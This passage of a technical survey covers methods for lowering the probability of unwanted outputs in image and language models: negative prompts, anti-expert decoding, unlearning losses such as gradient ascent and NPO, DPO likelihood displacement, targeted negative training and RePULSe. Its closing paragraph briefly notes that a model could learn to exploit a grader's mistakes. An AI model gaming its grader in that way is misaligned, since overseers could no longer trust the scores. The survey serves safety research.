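They compared LOGDIFF with subtraction at a constant weight of 1. The table shows the share of images that satisfied a NOT request, according to a classifier:

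| Images | No guidance | Constant weight | LOGDIFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured handwritten digits | 90.0% | 99.5% | 96.5% |
| Simple 3D shapes | 87.5% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| Celebrity faces | 52% | 75% | 80% |

On the first two datasets, constant subtraction removed more of the unwanted concept. LOGDIFF failed seven times as often on the digits, though it kept more variety. On faces, LOGDIFF was better at both removing the concept and keeping variety, with an FID of 23.6 compared with 32.9 for constant subtraction. Its advantage was clearest on longer formulas. With five AND or OR operations, 94% of its digit images satisfied the formula, compared with 75% for constant weights.

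For a single NOT, developers should also consider rejection sampling. The unguided digit model satisfied the request 90% of the time, so redrawing failures would take an average of 1.11 draws per accepted image, and every accepted image would pass the same classifier. For faces, the average would be fewer than two draws.

The molecule tests give little evidence that the negation worked. Alesiani and colleagues designed molecules to bind to one protein but not another (AND NOT), and measured binding with a docking score, where lower means stronger. The average scores were −9.01 for the wanted protein and −8.11 for the unwanted one. The averages were almost the same, −8.99 and −8.11, when they asked for molecules that bind to both (AND).

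Choi and colleagues object that the approach is fragile for free-form prompts. When π is close to 1, a small error in estimating it changes the weight a lot. For example, an estimate of 99% instead of 98% raises the weight from 49 to 99. π is also hard to estimate at all, because "everything except violence" is not a coherent category.

Choi and colleagues' own method estimates how strongly the unwanted concept is present from the differences between the model's predictions with and without the negative prompt. If the estimate is below a threshold, the method leaves the prediction unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the prediction that brings the estimate down to the threshold, although in practice they then enlarge the change. The quantity behind the estimate is an average log-probability, which one very unlikely output could dominate. They avoid this by applying the threshold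 to each image separately, so an image with no trace of the concept can't offset one that clearly shows it.

In the test with ordinary captions, the new method's images had an FID of 36.1 from the original model's images, compared with 51.7 for a negative prompt and 56.0 for the method of Koulischer and colleagues. They also asked 30 people to identify the artist imitated in each picture after removing Van Gogh's style. People recognised Van Gogh in 84% of the relevant pictures from the original model, 38% with a negative prompt and 26% with the new method. They still recognised other artists about 80% of the time. Violence was harder to remove, and a detector still flagged 25% to 30% of the images generated from adversarial prompts designed to elicit it.

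### Subtracting an anti-expert from a language model

Language models allow a similar subtraction one token at a time. A model's last layer gives each possible next token a logit, which equals the token's log-probability plus a constant, so subtracting one model's logits from another's divides their probabilities.

Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DExperts, in 2021. They fine-tuned one small model on harmless text, the expert, and another on toxic text, the anti-expert. At each step they added the expert's logits to those of a base model and subtracted the anti-expert's, giving

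p ∝ q · (expert/anti-expert)^w

If the base model is also the expert, this is again q^(1+w)/q_u^w. The total is always finite because the vocabulary is finite and softmax gives every token a positive probability. But, as with blocking forbidden words one at a time, rescaling at each token doesn't give the same distribution as applying the ratio to whole texts.

Suppose a text begins "My neighbour is a", and the model can continue with one of three words:

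| Next word | Base model | Anti-expert | ln(base/anti-expert) | Ratio, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 60% | 10% | 1.8 | 18% |
| moron | 39.99% | about 90% | −0.8 | under 0.1% |
| quartz | 0.01% | 0.00001% | 6.9 | 82% |

"Quartz" makes no sense here, and both models give it very little probability. But the anti-expert gives it only a thousandth of the probability that the base model does, so subtracting the anti-expert can make it the most likely word. Even at w = 1, its probability rises from 0.01% to 2.6%. If every position had such a word, a 50-word text would have a 73% chance of containing at least one.

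### The plausibility cutoff

Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues introduced contrastive decoding in 2022 to improve writing rather than prevent harm. It subtracts the log-probabilities of a small language model from those of a large one, because the small model is more prone to faults such as repetition. In the example, subtraction alone would score words by the fourth column and choose "quartz", so the method had to solve this problem to work.

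Li and colleagues therefore keep only words whose probability under the large model is at least a tenth of that of its most likely word. Here the most likely word has a probability of 60%, so the cutoff is 6%, which removes "quartz". With w = 2, the remaining probabilities are 99.6% for "teacher" and 0.4% for "moron". DExperts similarly discards the base model's unlikely words before combining the logits.

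The cutoff works because it uses only the base model's probabilities, so an implausible word stays ineligible however little probability the anti-expert gives it. But subtraction can still raise the probability of plausible harmful words that the anti-expert has failed to learn. Suppose the base model's probabilities are 50% for "teacher", 40% for "moron" and 10% for "crook", while the anti-expert's are 10%, 89.5% and 0.5%. All three words pass the cutoff. With w = 1, "moron" falls to 4% but "crook" rises to 43%, so the total probability of an insult drops only from 50% to 47%.

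The cutoff can also preserve the behaviour that the subtraction should remove. If the base model gives "moron" a probability of 95%, no other word can reach the cutoff of 9.5%, so the model produces "moron" every time, whatever the anti-expert's logits are. A lower cutoff would allow alternatives, but also more implausible words.

*Anchored Decoding* avoids this conflict because neither of its exponents is negative, so being unlikely under either model never raises a word's probability. But it requires a model that is safe to imitate, whereas subtraction requires only an example of what to avoid.

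## Training language models against undesirable outputs

Subtracting an anti-expert means running extra models for every token. Developers can instead fine-tune the language model itself to make unwanted text less likely. Softmax keeps the divergence between the fine-tuned model and the undesirable one finite for texts of limited length, but a single very rare string can still make it very large, as in the earlier examples.

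Softmax also keeps the total probability at one, so training that lowers the probability of one response raises the probability of others. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, points out that some of this probability goes to other text with the same meaning. The trained model's safety depends on which responses gain probability.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to lower the average log-probability of a collection of unwanted texts. Its name comes from increasing the loss that ordinary training reduces. Apart from a constant, it maximises the forward KL divergence D(q_u‖p), where q_u is the distribution of the unwanted texts. A forward KL constraint no longer affects training once the divergence reaches the limit b, but gradient ascent has no stopping point because its loss, like that of NegGrad for image models, has no lower bound.

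The training pressure against unwanted text doesn't weaken as the text becomes rare. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) notes that the gradient on an unwanted token's logit is 1 − p_t, where p_t is the token's probability, so it stays close to 1 when the token has almost disappeared. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability, which favours the alternatives that were already likely.

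Suppose a model can complete "My neighbour is a" with four words, and the developers apply gradient ascent to "moron" alone. The table shows the result of adjusting the logits directly, with a step size of 1:

| | moron | idiot | teacher | plumber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| After 5 steps | 0.3% | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| After 10 steps | under 0.1% | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% |

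After five steps, the probability of the unwanted word, "moron", is close to zero, but the probability of an insult has only fallen from 75% to 73%. After ten steps, the probability of an insult is 99%, because the last five steps barely affect "moron" and mainly shift probability from "teacher" to "idiot". *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when the unwanted output is already less likely.

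*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) derives a milder version by assuming that training leaves the proportions among the other words unchanged. The probability of "idiot" would then rise to 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 50%, so the model would still replace the word with its synonym half the time.

In a real network, all the logits depend on shared weights, so lowering one text's probability without limit damages the model's predictions for other texts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, called this catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each, and then has to forget some of them. Under gradient ascent, the model's general ability soon dropped to zero and its answers became gibberish. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, forgetting peaked after six training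 steps and then got much worse. Stopping early could help, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

*Crossing the Margin Cliff*, a later paper, found the same collapse. It left plain gradient ascent out of its comparison of 14 methods because the loss on text the model was meant to retain exploded within tens of steps and the general ability score fell to 0.000.

Adding ordinary training on good text doesn't fully solve the problem, because the unbounded term can still outweigh it.

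### Losses with a lower bound

Unlikelihood training, introduced by Sean Welleck and colleagues, minimises the loss −log(1 − p_t), which is never negative, for each unwanted token. The loss's gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by p_t/(1 − p_t). This factor is 1 when the token's probability is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 1%, so the gradient shrinks as the token becomes less likely.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method that Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares the model with its starting point. For an unwanted answer y to a prompt, the loss is

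(2/β) · log( 1 + (p(y)/q(y))^β )

where q is the base model and β > 0 controls how soon the push fades. The loss is never below zero. Its gradient is again that of gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

W = 2p(y)^β / ( p(y)^β + q(y)^β )

The weight starts at 1, when p and q are equal, and falls towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, an answer that has lost 50 nats of log-probability has a weight of about 0.013. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

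NPO still has no finite stopping point, because its loss reaches zero only when the answer's probability does. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

On TOFU, a statistical test compared each trained model with one that had never seen the authors to be forgotten, and a p-value above 0.05 counted as success. When 10% of the authors had to be forgotten, only NPO combined with training on the remaining authors passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. With adjusted weights, the combination also passed at 50% and 90%. Passing shows only that the test failed to tell the two models apart, but the other methods failed even this at 10%.

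In the same experiments, Zhang, Lin and colleagues tracked the KL divergence from the original model on questions about the forgotten authors. A minimum-divergence constraint could require forgetting by setting a lower limit on this divergence, since the original model knows the unwanted facts. Under gradient ascent the divergence grew very large, while under NPO it levelled off at a moderate value, and NPO achieved better forgetting. They concluded that this divergence may be a poor quantity to maximise, although earlier work had done so. A model that gives a fluent wrong answer is much closer to the original than one that produces gibberish.

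Two methods from 2026 set an explicit stopping point for training against unwanted text. *BLADE* (2026) makes the model's next-token predictions on that text more evenly spread, but only up to a set fraction of the maximum entropy, which keeps both the loss and its gradient bounded. *H2DF* (2026) compares each unwanted text with similar texts that the model never saw in training. Its effect fades once the loss on the unwanted text is about as high as the loss on the similar texts, and an optional second term lowers the loss if it goes too high. Matching the loss on unseen texts is a better target than the largest possible loss, since a model that had never seen the unwanted text would still give it some probability. However, a target for one text's loss doesn't determine what the model writes instead.

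### Forgetting the words but not the fact

After NPO, a model can still give the unwanted information in different words. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) gives the example of a model trained to forget an invented author. The model originally answered that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO, it answered "She mainly writes in English", even though the probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the overlap in wording with that answer had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20.

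To see whether this was typical, they sampled varied answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood. The most likely answers were the closest in meaning to the answer the model was being trained to forget. Both gradient ascent and NPO made these answers more likely at first. Gradient ascent later suppressed them too as the model broke down, but they stayed likely under NPO.

*ReLearn* (2025) describes a similar sequence, which it calls a probability seesaw. When training suppresses the most likely token, the second most likely token becomes the most likely. If suppression continues, probability spreads over random tokens.

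Li, Wang and colleagues respond by suppressing the likely replacements as well. One version of their method lowers the probability of the tokens that the model currently ranks highest. The other samples whole answers in which the model is confident and adds them to the unwanted texts. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 5% of the authors in TOFU, the whole-answer version achieved a combined score for forgetting and general ability of 0.60, compared with 0.53 for NPO and 0.62 for retraining without those authors. With 10% to forget, the gain over NPO was only 0.01.

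Another test was WMDP, which uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The whole-answer version cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on biology questions from 64% to 26%, about the level of guessing, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58% to 54%. NPO cut biology accuracy to 27% but lowered general knowledge accuracy to 44%.

The method assumes that the model should forget whatever it is confident about. That is reasonable when the question asks for a secret. In the four-word example, however, "teacher" is also a likely answer, so training could suppress it along with "idiot". The loss still has no lower bound and still doesn't specify what should replace the suppressed answers.

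### Preference training that lowers good answers

One might expect training on good answers as well as bad ones to settle where the probability goes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. NPO is DPO without the preferred answer. The DPO loss is

log( 1 + e^(−βΔ) ), where Δ = log( p(y⁺)/q(y⁺) ) − log( p(y⁻)/q(y⁻) )

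This loss is never negative, but it depends only on the gap Δ, which can widen while both answers become less likely. For example, if the preferred answer's probability falls from 50% to 10% and the rejected answer's falls from 40% to 0.4%, Δ rises from 0 to 3.0, and with β = 1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05. Other answers now make up 90% of the output instead of 10%, and the loss doesn't depend on what they are.

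Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained three small language models to prefer one single-word answer to another, using one prompt per run that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

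Training a model to prefer one token over another can make a third token gain on both, because of how the model computes logits. A token's logit is the inner product of the token's vector with the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose the first number in each vector measures how negative a word is and the second how emphatic it is, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is (−1, −1). A step in that direction changes the logits by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains on both.

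Razin and colleagues then tested the effect on safety. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt and used a judge model to identify refusals, which counted as preferred. Because the model already refused most requests, both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on test prompts were similar. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a competing helpfulness objective can't explain the result.

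Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by training only on pairs whose answers differ more. They scored each pair by how similar the model's internal states are for the two answers, adjusted the scores for length, and kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also occurs on test data, where the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected answers fell. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows mathematically that a training step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies. A good answer can therefore lose probability just because the model overestimates how often people prefer it.

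### Targeted negative training

Specifying the whole target distribution avoids these gaps. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) targets the distribution closest to the base model, in reverse KL, among those that give unwanted outputs zero probability. As with a harm-rate limit of zero, the solution removes those outputs and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

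They apply this one token at a time. In the four-word example, the target depends on which words the developers mark as unwanted:

| | moron | idiot | teacher | plumber | Divergence from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 25% | 20% | 5% | 0 |
| Target with "moron" marked | 0% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.69 nats |
| Target with both insults marked | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1.39 nats |

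"Teacher" stays four times as likely as "plumber" in every row. The order of removal makes no difference, so developers who mark "idiot" later reach the same target as if they had marked both insults at once. But until they do, "idiot" is twice as likely as before. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi acknowledge that their method can make unwanted words more common if nobody has flagged them. The total probability of an insult still falls from 75% to 50%, whereas gradient ascent raised it to 99%.

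A detector or a person first marks the unwanted tokens in texts generated by the base model. The base model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, so the target can be calculated exactly. The trained model then learns to match the target at marked positions and the base model everywhere else. Rescaling each token separately doesn't give the same distribution as removing whole unwanted texts, which is also true of blocking forbidden words during generation.

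KL divergence in either direction can measure the mismatch between the trained model and the target. KL(model ‖ target) would be infinite, because the target gives removed tokens zero probability and the model's softmax never does. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi therefore add 0.000001 to every target probability and rescale. An infinite value is inconvenient here, but it can't be mistaken for success, because the goal of training is to make this divergence small.

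They tested the method on a 220-million-parameter T5 model trained to reply to online comments. A toxicity detector flagged 8.2% of its replies. The table compares methods at settings that cut this rate by at least three quarters. BLEU measures how similar the replies are to the original model's, with 100 meaning identical. Both older methods also trained on the unmarked tokens in the usual way.

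| Method | BLEU | Toxic replies | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 8.2% | 16 | 4 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.6 | 1.8% | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | 37.1 | 1.7% | 23 | 1,122 |
| Targeted, reverse KL on marked tokens | 60.2 | 1.0% | 21 | 3 |

The 1,122 stray question marks show what can happen when training penalises some outputs without specifying what should replace them. Unlikelihood training lowered toxicity about as far as required, but its loss did not favour a sensible word over "??" at the marked positions.

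The advantage was smaller for invented facts in news summaries, which a simple automatic check found in 21% of T5's output. Only one version of targeted training cut that rate by three quarters. Its summaries contained fewer obvious errors than those from unlikelihood training, but were no more similar to the original model's. With a 1-billion-parameter version of PaLM 2, targeted training struggled to remove more than half of the invented facts, so training may not reach a target even when the target is exact.

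The target also has to stay fixed. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) builds a similar target by lowering the probability of unwanted tokens. When the target was recalculated from the model as it trained, the output tended to collapse to the most frequent token, so the method calculates the target once from the initial model.

### RePULSe

Targeted negative training can only correct unwanted text that someone has found. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Stephen Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) addresses this with a method called RePULSe.

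RePULSe trains a second language model, the proposal, to find outputs with low rewards. The proposal learns to imitate

t(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( −γ · r(x) )

where p is the current model, r is the reward and γ > 0 sets how strongly t favours low rewards. If one output in 100,000 has a reward of −5, all others have a reward of 0 and γ = 5, the bad output makes up more than 99.999% of t. The proposal minimises the forward KL, D(t‖proposal), because this penalises it for missing any kind of bad output.

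At each training step, RePULSe draws one set of samples from the current model and another from the proposal. It uses the first set for ordinary reinforcement learning. It weights the second set to correct for differences between the proposal and t, then applies gradient ascent to it with an overall weight α.

This use of gradient ascent doesn't have the usual unbounded loss. The distribution t changes with the model, and the average gradient of log p over outputs from t is exactly the gradient of

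log E_p[ exp(−γr) ]

If no reward exceeds r_max, this quantity can't fall below −γ · r_max. With a KL penalty of weight β, any optimum of the full objective has the form

p ∝ q · exp( ( r − (α/Z) · exp(−γr) ) / β ), where Z = E_p[ exp(−γr) ]

So RePULSe has a target, which the formula defines indirectly through Z. Outputs with the same reward keep the proportions they had in the base model, and a harmless output gets no extra probability for being rare. These results assume exact sampling from t. In practice, if the proposal misses some kind of harmful output, RePULSe reduces its probability no more than ordinary reinforcement learning would.

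Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. They also tested REINFORCE with an extra penalty on low rewards, and a version of RePULSe without a separate proposal. Every method drew the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model.

In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the probability of a listed swear word could be calculated exactly. The standard methods lowered this probability quickly and then made little progress, while RePULSe kept lowering it with almost the same average reward. The model wrote repetitive text such as "member member" when trained without a KL penalty, but wrote "good man" and "college professor" when the penalty was added.

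The larger tests used 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial, and two chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. An output counted as bad if its reward was below −5 for the smaller model, where most rewards lay between −5 and 5, or below −7 for the larger one, where most lay between −10 and 10. On new prompts, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad outputs, although for the smaller model the improvement appeared only where bad outputs were already rare. RePULSe also seemed to resist an automated attack better, but that test covered only ten prompts.

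RePULSe's advantage depended on training for long enough. With a weaker KL penalty, which slows convergence, RePULSe did much worse than ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of samples. The proposal model is also a risk in itself because it is trained to produce harmful text, and Zhao and colleagues warn about what could happen if someone stole a capable one.

### Comparing the methods

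| Method | Is the loss bounded below? | Does it specify where probability goes? | What did the tests measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No | No | Similarity to a retrained model; toxicity and invented facts |
| Unlikelihood | Yes | No | Toxicity and invented facts |
| NPO | Yes | No | Similarity to a retrained model |
| Suppressing likely replacements | No | No, but it rules out more outputs | Remaining knowledge, including rephrased answers |
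| DPO | Yes | Only the gap between two answers | Refusals of unsafe requests |
| Targeted negative training | Yes | Yes | Toxicity and invented facts |
| RePULSe | Yes, with bounded rewards and exact sampling | Yes, through the reward and the KL penalty | Rate of very low rewards; resistance to attack |

A model's distance from one retrained without the unwanted data is a more useful measure than its distance from an undesirable model, because a model that produces gibberish scores badly on the first measure. This measure works for invented authors because researchers can train a model that never saw them. For toxicity or dangerous advice, researchers usually have no such model.

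Nonsense can score perfectly on simple measures of distance from the unwanted answer. When Li, Wang and colleagues applied gradient ascent, one model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always". It scored 0.00, the best possible score, on all three standard measures of remaining knowledge. The researchers therefore also had a language model judge whether answers were fluent and whether they still conveyed the original information.

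The tests of targeted negative training and RePULSe come closer to measuring harm, but each used the same detector or reward model for training and grading. A model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would also score well. In the DPO experiment, the training loss fell while refusals became rarer, and the researchers noticed this only because they counted refusals separately.
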